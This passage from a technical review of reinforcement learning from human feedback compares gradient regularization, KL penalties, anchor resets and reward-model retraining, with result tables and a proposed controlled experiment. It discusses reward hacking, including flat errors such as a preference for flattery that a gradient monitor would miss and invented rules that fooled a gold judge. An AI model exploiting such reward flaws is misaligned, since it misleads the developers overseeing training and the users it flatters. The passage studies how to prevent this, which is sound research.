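Gradient regularization replaces the anchor with a preference for a certain kind of solution. It penalizes the squared size of the gradient of the average reward J:

$$\max_\theta\;\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\big\|^2$$

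This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that a penalty on the gradient, which favours flat regions, also favours accurate scores. Similar answers rarely get very different scores in a flat region, and if true quality changes smoothly from one answer to a similar one, a big gap between their scores must be an error.

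They prove the last step by calculating how much such errors add to the reward model's loss:

$$\text{extra loss}\;\ge\;2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

P is the probability that two of the policy's answers lie within a distance δ of each other but have scores that differ by more than K. True rewards can differ by at most Lδ over that distance, and σ is the sigmoid. If K is 3, Lδ is 0.2 and P is 0.1, the extra loss is at least 0.03 nats. Inferring flat scores from flat weights requires assuming that answers are points in a continuous space and that the policy adds normally distributed noise, so for language models the evidence has to come from experiments.

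The method needs a second gradient after a tiny step in the weights. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

The researchers also use flatness to explain why resets work. In their summarization tests, resets did better than either a lower β or a β that fell on a schedule designed to match the resets, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the KL penalty. The proxy reward rose about as much with a lower β, but resets gave a higher gold reward. After each reset, the gradient grew quickly, then shrank once the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs fell with it. This suggests that training should continue well past the point where the reward levels off, whereas Fu and colleagues advise stopping there. The advice may differ because each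 round here remained tied to a recent reference model.

Resets raised the summarization win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. They made no difference for the strongest model in the comparison, which already won 82.5% of the time.

Gradient regularization without any KL term did better still in most of the other tests. The chat columns show win rates against reference answers, and the mathematics columns show accuracy:

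| Method | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Mathematics with rules, 1.5B | Mathematics with a judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 21.7% | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 27.6% | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 27.1% | 49.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient regularization | 29.2% | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

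The KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers put it in the loss, where Shah and colleagues found that it works less well than in the reward, and they didn't tune its strength for the mathematics tasks. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularization for those tasks either, but they tried a higher learning rate for it, which helped. They also repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter chat experiment with three different reward models. Gradient regularization did better with the two less accurate models, but resets did better with the most accurate one, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

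The theory also has a gap, which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge. They show that sharp regions contain errors, but not that flat regions are free of them. A reward model might overrate a whole family of similar answers by the same amount. Gradient regularization would then favour the hack, and a developer monitoring the size of the gradient would see no sign of trouble. The researchers did not encounter this in their experiments, but the invented rules that fooled the gold judge in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues could be an example, if rewording the trick left its top score unchanged. A general preference for flattery or length could be another.

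### Comparing the choices under equal pressure

Each approach has worked well in some experiments. A fixed KL penalty best preserved image quality, while resetting the anchor worked best in summarization and with the most accurate chat reward model. Retrained reward models beat frozen ones in summarization and chat. Dropping the penalty worked with rule-based rewards, and gradient regularization did best in most of the comparisons its developers ran. But these results come from different models, rewards and lengths of training, and several of the most successful methods changed two things at once.

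A fair experiment would vary the two anchors separately. The reference model could be fixed, periodically reset or absent, and the reward model could be frozen, retrained on reweighted old labels or retrained on new ones. That gives nine combinations, and gradient regularization could be added to each. Every run would need the same starting policy, number of samples and tuning effort. The total number of human labels should also be equal, because otherwise retraining could do better just by using more data. A frozen reward model would get all its labels at the start, while one retrained on new labels would get some of them later.

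Researchers should compare the methods' true reward both at the same number of samples and at the same divergence from the original model, because one method may move the policy much further than another with the same number of samples. They should also continue every run well past the point where true reward peaks with the frozen anchor, since an updated anchor may only postpone the decline.

The reward should contain two planted flaws with known starting rates. One could be a sharp error, such as a high score for a particular string of symbols, and the other a flat error, such as a broad preference for flattery. Gradient regularization should suppress the symbols but may not suppress the flattery. Retraining on new labels should remove both, unless the labelers also prefer flattery.
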